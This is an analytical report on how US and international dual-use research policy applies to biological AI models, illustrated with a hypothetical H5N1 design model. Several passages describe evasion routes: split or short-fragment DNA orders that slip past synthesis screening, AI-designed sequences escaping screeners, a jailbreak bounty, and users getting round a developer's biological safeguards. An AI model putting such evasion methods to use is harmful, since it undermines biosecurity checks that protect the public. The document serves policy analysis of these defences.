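Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to train a model on virus genomes and then publishes the weights. Later the team decides to build one of the model's designs, a version of H5N1 bird flu that the model predicts will spread more easily between mammals.

| Step | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | No requirement | Voluntary review of whether to do the project | Evaluation and a written attestation, which the review body may audit |
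| Publish the weights | No requirement | Voluntary plan for sharing | No specific requirement |
| Plan to build the design | Notice to the IRE, then a mitigation plan that the funder must approve | Review by the IRE, the funder and, for a possible pandemic pathogen, a department-level panel | No federal funding if it is DGOF; IRE analysis and independent review if it is potential DGOF |

The 2026 attestation is the only binding requirement in the table that applies during training. It concerns work with biological agents, so the team can truthfully answer no even if it expects the model to be very good at designing dangerous viruses. The team would have to answer yes if it had a partner in a country of concern.

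The 2026 policy does even less than the 2024 policy to control the publication of model weights, which cannot be reversed. Investigators must keep evaluating their research throughout a project, but posting weights does not introduce an agent. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on potential DGOF research, but a team can post weights online without going through a journal. Anyone in a country of concern could then download them, since the policy restricts where funded research takes place and who conducts it, not who uses the results.

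The policies differ most once the team wants to make the virus. In 2012, H5N1 was on the list of agents and greater transmissibility was on the list of effects, so the team would have taken the project to its IRE. If the design had been based on an unlisted virus, the DURC policies would not have applied, though the separate 2017 framework might have applied if the health department was funding the work. The 2024 policy would also have covered some unlisted viruses, if the experiment could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). The 2026 policy covers any virus that meets its definition.

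Whether the 2026 policy bans the experiment may depend on confidence in the model's predictions. An experiment intended to make a virus spread more easily "seeks" one of the seven outcomes, and no federal agency may fund it if the result could cause a serious outbreak. The team might reply that its model is often wrong and that it only wants to test a prediction. If officials accepted this, the project would count as potential DGOF research and go to the IRE and the review body. The mitigation plan would then have to make the experiment safer, perhaps by testing one viral protein instead of a whole virus.

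Neither group of reviewers is required to include someone who understands machine learning. An IRE must have at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. The fields required on the new review body range from microbiology to cybersecurity and law enforcement. AI is not among them, although the body can add other relevant fields. Reviewers might therefore have trouble deciding how seriously to take the model's prediction.

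If a design that looked harmless turned out to spread unexpectedly well after work began, the team would have to stop at once and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. If the work were privately funded, the team could build the H5N1 design without breaking this policy, but the select-agent rules would still apply and the university would have to include the work in its annual report to its main funder.

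The policy would probably not cover less alarming designs, such as an AI-designed bacteriophage that infects new strains. The phage is a biological agent with a different host range, but it would be difficult to argue that it could seriously harm society. The policy's requirement of serious consequences therefore avoids a problem in the 2024 advice, which covered models for designing any "novel biological agent".

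In 2023 the NSABB relied on laboratory review to catch dangerous designs. The 2026 policy makes that review much stricter for the American team, and a separate policy from November 2026 adds checks on the synthetic DNA the team would need to order. The stricter review is a stronger safeguard against a federally funded laboratory making a dangerous virus, but it does little to stop anyone else from using the model once its weights are public. A foreign laboratory with no US funding could build the same design, while the team that made the model might be unable to get funding to test the model's prediction.

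### Reactions from scientists

Lipsitch had given the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the guidance before it, but he thought the ways officials might apply its replacement "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believed the government intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally.

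Gronvall also objected that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. If a team's biological AI model had predicted that a virus would become more transmissible, the team would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have expected it. The threat of losing five years of funding might therefore discourage laboratories from making such predictions, even when the predictions would help scientists avoid a dangerous experiment.

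ASM supports strong oversight but thinks the bans will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). But he saw value in the rules on foreign research as a step toward bringing other countries up to American standards. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other infectious disease and biosafety experts also feared for outbreak preparedness.

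In its news release welcoming the policy, the health department said it would continue to support research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. This offers some reassurance to vaccine developers, but less to scientists studying how viruses evade immunity, whose work may contribute to a vaccine only years later. Neither ASM's statement nor CIDRAP's report discusses the exemption for computational research.

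### Deadlines in 2026 and 2027

If the deadlines are counted from July 20, agencies had until October 18, 2026, to establish the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions and publish, as appropriate, a list of entities of concern. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release on July 28, which would move the dates to October 26 and November 25. The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, but its implementation section gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day period.

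It is unclear whether agencies met either deadline. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for researchers, still included advice that institutions watch for agency guidance. The list already included NIH's November 13 instructions on DNA synthesis screening, so Harvard would probably have added new guidance on DGOF research fairly quickly. This suggests, but does not prove, that NIH was late, and it provides no evidence about other agencies or the review body.

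Any delay affects scientists directly, because NIH is keeping the projects it paused in 2025 on hold until its guidance and the review body are in place. Without the list of entities of concern, modelers also cannot be sure which foreign partners would make their work ineligible.

The next deadline is January 16, 2027. By then, institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must have an IRE, an official contact for DGOF research and annual training for researchers. Agencies should also have added the new terms to every life-sciences grant and contract. If agencies take the full 180 days to issue their guidance, institutions could receive it on the day their IREs have to be ready.

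| Feature | Laboratory research under the 2026 policy | Purely computational research under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | Involvement of an entity of concern; threatening research in countries with inadequate oversight |
| Trigger | The investigator's evaluation and written attestation | The same attestation, usually negative |
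| Reviewer | The IRE and the independent review body, then the funder | The funder, which checks attestations and foreign partners |
| Mitigation plan | Changes to the experiment, with safeguards | None |
| Enforcement lever | Loss of federal funding and up to five years' ineligibility | The same for a false attestation; no penalty for releasing a dangerous model |
| Adoption status | Adopted as a binding condition, with implementation unfinished | Attestation and foreign-partner rules adopted as a binding condition; no general review of models |

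## Controls adopted elsewhere and bills before Congress

The 2026 research policy requires little of modelers beyond an attestation. Most other official US safeguards apply later, when a customer orders DNA or a company has a trained model to release. So far, only the rules on buying DNA are binding.

### From voluntary screening to a purchasing rule

Section 4.4(b) of President Biden's 2023 executive order told OSTP to set out how DNA suppliers should check the sequence and the customer before filling an order, a process called nucleic acid synthesis screening. OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024, and officials presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes it as a condition of federal life-sciences funding. Researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA,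 and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Those suppliers, which included cloud labs and universities with their own synthesis facilities, largely vouched for their own compliance.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order, but his May 2025 order on biological research renewed its link between screening and federal funding. According to Hopkins, a new framework was due by August 1, 2025. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen properly, and for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation.

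The plan also dealt with split orders, in which a customer divides a dangerous sequence into fragments and buys them from different companies, so each company sees only a harmless-looking piece. The administration wanted suppliers to share data that would help them spot such customers. Hopkins suggested a third party run a database of this data, so that suppliers could not inspect one another's orders, but thought Congress would probably have to pay for it.

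On June 3, 2026, an open letter organized with help from the think tank FAI called on Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The AI executives were asking for a legal duty on the DNA industry, which also wanted it because careful suppliers had been competing with firms that saved money by skipping the checks.

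### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers.

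To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and red-team the screeners and suppliers. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training provider CITI Program.

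Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it, so the policy requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with a limited exception for offline use.

The penalties resemble those in the July 2026 research policy. An institution can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027.

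Suppose the university team with the H5N1 bird flu model has federal funding. The screening policy does not affect its decision to train the model or publish the weights. When the team orders a mutated flu gene, the supplier checks the team's identity and the screener compares the gene with the list. If the screener flags the order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The IRE and the government's review body are still responsible for reading the team's research plan and weighing the experiment's benefits against its risks, and the supplier does not have to do either.

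The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on developers of AI models or biological design tools. A developer that receives federal life-sciences funding and buys DNA would have to follow the purchasing rule, but only as a customer.

The National Academies and NIST have warned that AI-designed sequences could escape current screening tools. NTI's staff want Congress to authorize NIST to test screeners against such sequences.

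### Weaknesses in the screening policy

Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that it goes far enough, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news report. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could still order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones.

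NIST has to write standards and verify screeners within months, but these duties depend on available funding. Esvelt also expects a large increase in work for institutional biosafety officers, who would also help with any new review of models.

Like DURC review, the policy does not bind companies or individuals without federal funding. A private company could design a virus with its own model and buy the DNA from a supplier that serves only private customers and does no screening. Suppliers with federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes they will. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might also adopt screening to keep selling to American customers.

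NTI's staff want Congress to cover the remaining buyers by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that would apply to every supplier selling to US or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules. S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, was still in the Senate Commerce Committee that June, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup.

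### Government testing and Executive Order 14409

Federal testing of AI models has remained voluntary. Under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST received access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

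The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have expertise in biology. Most of these models are large language models, and Hopkins argues that CAISI should also offer tests to the developers of a very small number of biological AI models. In her view, chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a known weapon, while some biological models could also make the worst possible weapon more harmful, for instance by designing a pathogen that evades existing vaccines.

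Hopkins's example of a large biological model is Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train. It is smaller than the leading language models, but its training data may give it more worrying biological abilities. She would therefore choose models for testing based on their data and how easily they work with other models, as well as their size. She wants CAISI to concentrate on pandemic risks, because running dozens of tests for every kind of biological harm would be expensive and could distract from the worst dangers.

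President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, created another voluntary review. Developers can give the government 30 days to examine a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials had until August 1 to determine, using classified tests, which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

The order does not seem to cover biological risks directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, a model qualifies because of its cyber capabilities, and none of the order's nine tasks concerns biology. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking may also contain a lot of information about viruses, but its reviewers would have no instruction to test for that. The H5N1 model would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to sensors and lasers, which are "dual-use" in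 the export-control sense, not the DURC sense.

The administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a finished model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the concern was again hacking.

### Developers' own risk frameworks

OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 that explains how it assesses and reduces four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. The company also runs competitions to find weaknesses in its safeguards. In the most recent, it offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets ChatGPT to ignore its biological safety rules.

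OpenAI assesses itself, as investigators do in the first step of DURC review, but it can also decide whether its own safeguards are good enough. However, OpenAI's framework covers work that DURC review does not.

The following month, Anthropic published a proposal for governments to adopt. Developers of the most advanced models would have to test them, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A second part covers how society could prepare for biological and cyber threats. Anthropic's four risk categories include automated research and development, so the proposal comes closer to addressing AI research. But a developer's duties would still begin with testing a model, and no committee would review research plans beforehand.

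It is hard to control a model once people are using it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had evaded its biological safeguards, including restrictions on access from certain regions. The users were working scientists who may have had legitimate reasons for their work, and the company did not claim that they meant any harm.

| Feature | Synthesis screening policy | NIST's testing agreements | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's proposal |
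|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Orders of 50 or more nucleotides, and benchtop synthesizers | Major new models from two companies | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | OpenAI's models, for four kinds of risk | The most advanced models, for four kinds of risk |
| Trigger | A purchase by a recipient of federal life-sciences funding | A model close to release | A planned release, if the developer takes part | The company's own risk assessment | Tests of a model |
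| Reviewer | The supplier and a verified screener | NIST | Federal security agencies | OpenAI | The developer, answerable to a government agency |
| Mitigation plan | Customer checks, reports and locks on machines | Not specified | Not specified | The company's safeguards | Steps to reduce catastrophic risks |
| Enforcement lever | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | None | None | None outside the company | An agency's oversight, with penalties not specified |
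| Adoption status | Adopted as a binding condition, in full from October 2027 | Adopted as voluntary guidance | Adopted as voluntary guidance | Adopted as voluntary guidance | Proposed only |

### A national board for risky research

The main bill Congress has considered for reviewing research before it starts, the *Risky Research Review Act*, would create an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board's decisions would bind the funding agency, whereas the review body under the July 2026 policy only makes recommendations.

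The president would appoint nine members: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other scientists from outside government, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years. The bill does not reserve a seat for an AI expert, although the board could set up advisory panels of outside experts.

An applicant for federal life-sciences funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the project is high-risk. The agency would check the answer and notify the board at least 30 days before making the award. For a high-risk project, the board would have 120 days to approve or refuse the funding by majority vote. If it approved, it would also set minimum requirements for containment, security and staff. In an emergency, the agency could provide temporary funding if the board had not decided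 within 15 days.

If a project became high-risk after it started, the researchers would have to pause it within 24 hours and notify the agency within five days. Anyone who knowingly gave a false answer could face debarment, or exclusion from federal funding. Federal employees who knowingly failed to check the answers would face discipline and the loss of any security clearance. The bill authorizes $30 million a year for the board through 2035.

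The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), in the version that the committee sent to the full Senate, does not mention AI or in silico research but could cover some of this work. Under the bill, "life sciences research" includes bioinformatics. Research is high-risk if it is DURC "involving a high-consequence pathogen" or an experiment that may make such a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. The bill counts bird flu as a high-consequence pathogen.

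The H5N1 model could meet the bill's definition of DURC, which is close to the one in the 2024 policy. It is less clear whether training on genome sequences "involves" the pathogen. A narrow reading would require a virus in a laboratory, as the earlier policies did.

The board could settle the question itself, because it would have the final say on what the definitions mean and could add categories of research to DURC by majority vote. Agencies would also have to notify it of every life-sciences award, including those whose applicants had said the work was not high-risk, and it could choose to review any of them. It could therefore start reviewing federally funded biological AI models without a new law. In its decisions, it would have to consider "information risks", which might count against publishing a model, and whether a safer method could bring the same benefits, which might favor using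 a model in place of an experiment.

Like the DURC policies, the bill would not reach a company that trained the same model without seeking federal money.

Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced the bill, S. 854, on March 5, 2025. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved it that July and sent it to the full Senate without amendment in September. It was still waiting for a vote in June 2026, according to PolicySoup, and its House counterpart, H.R. 1864, was still in committee. The Senate committee had approved an earlier version in September 2024, but it never became law. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

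### Bills on AI and biological data

Other bills mention AI or biological tools more directly but would not create a reviewer for research projects. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would give CAISI a basis in law. The center's many tasks would include examining safeguards against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. It would use public information or what developers chose to provide, and following its best practices would be voluntary. Senators from both parties introduced the bill on February 26, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

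A June 2026 draft of H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would similarly let developers sign voluntary agreements for government evaluations of their AI systems, including for biological threats. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the draft explicitly mentions biology, but both cover AI systems, not research plans.

S. 4069, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, which also went to the Senate Commerce Committee, would make it easier to train biological AI models. The bill would set standards for biological data and require some federally funded projects to produce AI-ready data, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*, from NSCEB, a national commission on biotechnology. The H5N1 team might benefit from better training data. Bloomfield and colleagues, by contrast, want to restrict new data on how mutations make viruses more dangerous.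 The two goals are compatible, since an agency could standardize a dataset and still limit access to it, but S. 4069 is mainly about making data usable.

The *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (S. 4363) would require the next federal assessment of biological threats to analyze the risks of engineering biology, identify gaps in the current rules and include detailed proposals for new legislation. The bill does not name AI, but its definition of risk includes the misuse of "methods, tools, or information", which could easily cover biological AI models. The agencies would also have to consult life scientists who had received no federal grant or contract in the previous five years. Senators Tim Kaine and Ted Budd introduced the bill on April 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

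| Feature | Risky Research Review Act (S. 854) | S. 3952 | S. 4069 | S. 4363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | DURC with high-consequence pathogens, and gain-of-function research | AI systems | Biological data for AI | Risks of engineering biology |
| Trigger | An application for federal funding | Public or volunteered information about a system | Federally funded research that produces such data | The next biodefense threat assessment |
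| Reviewer | The funding agency, then the new board | CAISI, in an advisory role | None; NIST would write standards | None; agencies would write an analysis |
| Mitigation plan | Minimum containment, security and staffing controls | Voluntary best practices | None for misuse | Recommendations to Congress |
| Enforcement lever | Refusal of funding, and debarment for false answers | None | Requirements for some federally funded research | None |
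| In silico or AI research | Possibly covered, if the board interprets the definitions broadly | Tests of systems, but no review of projects | Support for model training, but no review | Possibly part of the study, but no review |
| Adoption status | Proposed only; awaiting a Senate vote in June 2026 | Proposed only; sent to committee | Proposed only; sent to committee | Proposed only; sent to committee |

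## How international bodies and other governments have brought AI into dual-use research governance

American funding rules have little effect on a laboratory abroad that takes no US money. Two international efforts might reach it: guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and negotiations under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. People in both forums worry about AI, but neither forum has produced a binding rule on AI research. Binding rules still come from national governments and funders. Whether those rules cover a biological AI model depends mainly on whether officials wrote them for one field or for risky research in general.

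### WHO's framework

WHO published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. WHO calls it the first global framework of its kind. It combines guidance on preventing laboratory accidents, protecting dangerous materials and information from theft, and overseeing dual-use research.

WHO describes DURC as peaceful research that "could easily be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". Unlike the 2012 US policy, this definition does not list agents or effects or set a minimum level of harm. It covers information as well as products, and WHO counts bioinformatics as a life science, so the H5N1 bird flu model would easily fit.

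WHO deliberately omits lists, arguing that science moves fast enough to make them outdated and leave new technologies unreviewed. It prefers rules flexible enough to cover technologies that do not exist yet. However, this gives a committee no clear limit on what to review. A general tool for predicting protein shapes might count as easy to misapply, depending on who is reading the definition.

The WHO framework is about health-related research, so it addresses AI only where AI overlaps with biology. In a single sentence in the glossary, WHO adds that the principles behind its definition of dual-use research "are also applicable to other scientific fields". Grinbaum and Adomaitis made much the same argument about language models a year later.

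WHO's other remarks on AI are brief. It warns that people could misuse drug-discovery software to identify toxic molecules, a danger Urbina and colleagues had demonstrated, and that AI might aid cyberattacks. It also notes that existing rules may not cover risks that arise where biology meets AI, chemistry or nanotechnology. None of the seven practice scenarios at the back of the framework is devoted to AI, but one covers mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes and tests large numbers of mutations. A team would use this method to produce the kind of flu data used to train an H5N1 model.

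### What WHO asks of each group

The framework gives separate checklists to governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and companies.

Governments are ultimately responsible for setting the standards everyone else must meet. WHO suggests that they pass laws, register institutions that do certain kinds of work, allow outside audits and require a written risk assessment when someone proposes a new and particularly risky type of research. In 2022 it found that many countries had biosafety laws but few had laws explicitly covering dual-use research.

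Scientists first assess their own work, as in the US system, and their institution checks it through internal audits, peer review or a committee. WHO suggests that funders include questions about misuse on their application forms and ask peer reviewers to consider the answers. A funder can also make a grant conditional on the scientist considering a safer method or changing the publication plans. If an institution is known to have neglected its duties, funders could review its existing and pending grants, which WHO considers a powerful tool.

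WHO says publishers should have a policy for manuscripts that someone could foreseeably misuse, editors trained to notice them, and options such as delaying publication or cutting passages. It also asks funders and publishers whether they protect the careers of researchers who decide not to publish. Brundage and colleagues had already raised this concern about the careers of AI researchers.

Under this approach, the H5N1 team would face questions from its funder before the grant, from its university during the project and from a journal at the end. If the team posted the model's weights online instead, it would avoid the journal's questions. WHO advises scientists and funders to reassess the risks whenever a project produces unexpected findings, which suits AI models better than a single review at the start.

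Companies have their own checklist, whether or not they take public money. It covers whether someone could misuse the information, data or methods their work generates. The checklist is only advice, because the framework is "not intended to be prescriptive" and sets no specific standards or penalties. WHO seems to doubt that soft measures are enough. In an illustrative table, it scores government oversight and reporting requirements as better at preventing malicious misuse than codes of conduct, though it cautions that the scores depend on context.

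### What WHO has added since 2022

WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* first met in January 2024. According to WHO's page on the group, its 20 members advise WHO on biorisks and dual-use research, and AI is one of the fields of expertise WHO sought. The group does not review projects. Two members, Marc Lipsitch and Anita Cicero, had signed the 2023 letter that called it premature to bring AI models into the US policy.

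With the group's help, WHO issued a supplement to the framework in February 2026. *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* explains how governments, laboratory leaders, biodefense scientists, companies and young people can use the framework. It recommends regular risk assessments and a lot of training, and refers institutions to the framework's advice on setting up review boards. It does not mention AI, although WHO had named AI as a source of gaps more than three years earlier. WHO also acknowledges in the supplement that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. A university that wanted to review the H5N1 model would therefore have to create its own standard, as it would for a laboratory experiment.

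*Governance of dual-use research*, the report of WHO's September 2025 meeting with journal publishers and editors, lists AI among the things that make manuscripts harder to assess. Its conclusions call for more expertise in emerging fields and better management of "sensitive data and code". The 2022 checklist for publishers mentioned data, methods and information, so adding code is a small step towards covering computational research. The participants also recognized that authors can publish through other routes.

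In July 2026 WHO published a separate document, *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, on the difficulties that such research creates for ethics review, with recommendations for the people involved. Brenneis wanted the ethics committees that review this research to look for dual-use risks in AI as well. That would change their job considerably, since the H5N1 model has no human participants to protect.

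WHO has also built a questionnaire, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, to find gaps in the oversight of biological risks. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, or UNIDIR (2026), describes versions for countries and for institutions. The user completes a series of steps and receives a risk score and a list of priorities. The score measures the quality of oversight, so a country could score well even if no one had examined any AI models.

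Some countries are trying to put the framework into practice. WHO's *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop* (2026) reports on a meeting in Kuala Lumpur where officials, academics and companies worked on national oversight of DURC. Uganda has piloted the framework, and WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* introduces the pilot by describing the convergence of the life sciences, biotechnology and AI. A biosafety and biosecurity group within the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership for preventing and responding to epidemics, also backed the framework in its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), written with AI and other emerging technologies in mind.

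WHO found in 2022 that many countries had no structures for governing biorisks, so it would be unfair to expect them to begin with AI. A first committee for laboratory research may be more useful. But a country only now writing its rules could include AI models from the start.

### Scientific advice for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention legally bars its member countries from developing or stockpiling biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, whatever their origin or method of production, so the ban already covers a weapon designed with AI. It does not settle what to do about a university that publishes a useful AI model for peaceful reasons. The treaty also has no organization to verify compliance and no permanent body of scientists to tell member countries what has become technically possible.

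In 2022 the member countries of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. One of its tasks is to recommend a mechanism for reviewing developments in science and technology. Scientists from all five of the UN's regional groups tested the idea in a simulated meeting on the benefits and risks of AI in Trieste in February 2024, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

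The mechanism now under negotiation would consist mainly of a Review Group open to every member country and a smaller Reporting Committee that would do more of the technical work. Working groups could study particular subjects for a fixed time. The experts would act as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

This would make the mechanism something like an international NSABB. It would review fields of science and have no authority over individual projects. The H5N1 model might appear in a report as an example of what AI can now do, but its developers would not have to notify anyone, change their plans or wait for permission. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August 2026 agreed that the body should remain strictly advisory. They also warned that scientific advice has an effect only once someone translates it into terms diplomats can use.

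In UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), the biosecurity expert Cassidy Nelson urges countries to specify in advance that the advisory body's first broad theme will be the convergence of AI and the life sciences. She argues that developers update AI models within weeks while diplomacy takes years, so it would be a mistake to create the body and then spend another year deciding what it should examine. Her proposal would give AI priority in the treaty's scientific work, but it would not create a DURC-style review of AI research.

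Governments are also interested in using AI to enforce the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, the United States encouraged other countries to join an American-led initiative on AI verification. Researchers in Hamburg are working on a modest version, an AI model that looks for signs that a factory has replaced its usual strain of bacteria with one that makes something harmful. This has little to do with reviewing AI research, although the same diplomatic meeting could now discuss AI both as a danger and as a tool for inspection.

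### The August 2026 session

The working group's 2025 meetings ended in a procedural deadlock that kept it from adopting a final report, and it tried again in 2026. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, covers the most recent session, held in Geneva from August 17 to 21.

The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, began by talking about AI. He mentioned recent reports that scientists had used it to design viruses never seen in nature, and said the combination of AI and biology was creating security problems as well as medical opportunities. He feared a gap between what the technology could do and countries' ability to understand it and prevent misuse, and he presented the working group as the way to close that gap.

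Delegates then spent most of the week on wording. They agreed that the Review Group would report to the member countries every year, with a compilation every five years for the treaty's review conference. They also settled the provisions on temporary working groups and the Review Group's topics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the reporting arrangements as an area of measurable progress.

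The annual reports matter particularly for AI. Some delegations had wanted only the five-yearly conference to consider the mechanism's findings, but by the time delegates discussed a report on biological AI models, the tools it described could have been several generations out of date.

Delegates ended the session without settling other parts of the mechanism. They had asked what should happen to an expert who fails to declare a conflict of interest, a problem that could easily arise with AI because many experts work for companies that sell the technology. They had also postponed deciding where the new bodies would need consensus. If experts could report only what every country accepted, one government might be able to block an unwelcome finding. Speakers at the UNIDIR event sensibly suggested recording the disagreement in the report instead.

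The hardest disputes were about other matters, above all export controls. Some importing countries want the right to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials or technology, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. A rule on who may download a biological AI model would probably cause the same dispute, because managed access also involves one party deciding whether another can be trusted.

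Delegates struggled to agree even on how the draft report should refer to the voluntary Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, if at all. The guidelines, which experts at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins helped to write, are principles for scientists' codes of conduct that cover, among other things, how to manage research and share its findings. In an earlier draft, countries would "endorse" the guidelines. China said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", Iran proposed "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence.

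By the end of the week, the treaty's support staff counted 93.5% of the draft text as agreed, formally or informally. That figure overstates the progress, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was hopeful but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

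As of early December 2026, the mechanism is still only a proposal. The working group's last session runs from December 7 to 11, and the annual meeting of member countries follows from December 14 to 16. If delegates adopt the report, the 2027 review conference can consider creating the mechanism. Meyer wanted that conference to be able to put parts of the report into effect immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032.

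### Countries that review by field

National rules can bind scientists directly, and many apply to a particular field or material. WHO's survey of existing practice gives several examples as of 2022.

In the United Kingdom, every organization that does genetic modification must register with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and seek its approval for some kinds of research. Each must also have an internal committee that reviews the research and its risk assessment and can refuse permission. This is stronger than American DURC review in one respect, because it is a legal duty that applies regardless of who funds the work. But the duty applies only to genetic modification. The H5N1 team could train and publish its model without consulting the committee, and would need to consult it only before making one of the predicted mutants.

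Canada has a nationwide system under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which the Public Health Agency of Canada oversees. The act is also legally binding, but its title indicates that it covers pathogens and toxins, which AI models do not contain.

France has had a council since 2015 that advises on how biological research could be misused and how to prevent it. The Netherlands' Biosecurity Office provides information to the government and to institutions that work with high-risk pathogens, knowledge or technologies. Either body could take up biological AI models fairly easily, because its remit includes knowledge as well as organisms. However, WHO describes both as giving advice and information, not as approving research.

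Rules of this kind are easy to apply because laboratory staff know whether they are modifying an organism. But the rules do not cover a person elsewhere who downloads the model, and neither does the laboratory review that the NSABB relied on in 2023.

### Countries that review by risk

Other systems review research for possible misuse, whatever the field. The clearest example is Germany's local committees for security-relevant research, which can consider AI projects as readily as virus experiments. But they had seen very few AI projects by 2023, and researchers may ignore their advice.

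The European Union attaches conditions to its research grants through its Ethics Appraisal Scheme, which has special questions and requirements for projects with a risk of misuse. The European Commission's guidance covers the misuse of "materials, technologies and information", a phrase that is not limited to biology. The Commission asks applicants to consider appointing an independent ethics adviser, a project security officer or a board of outside experts to help design safeguards.

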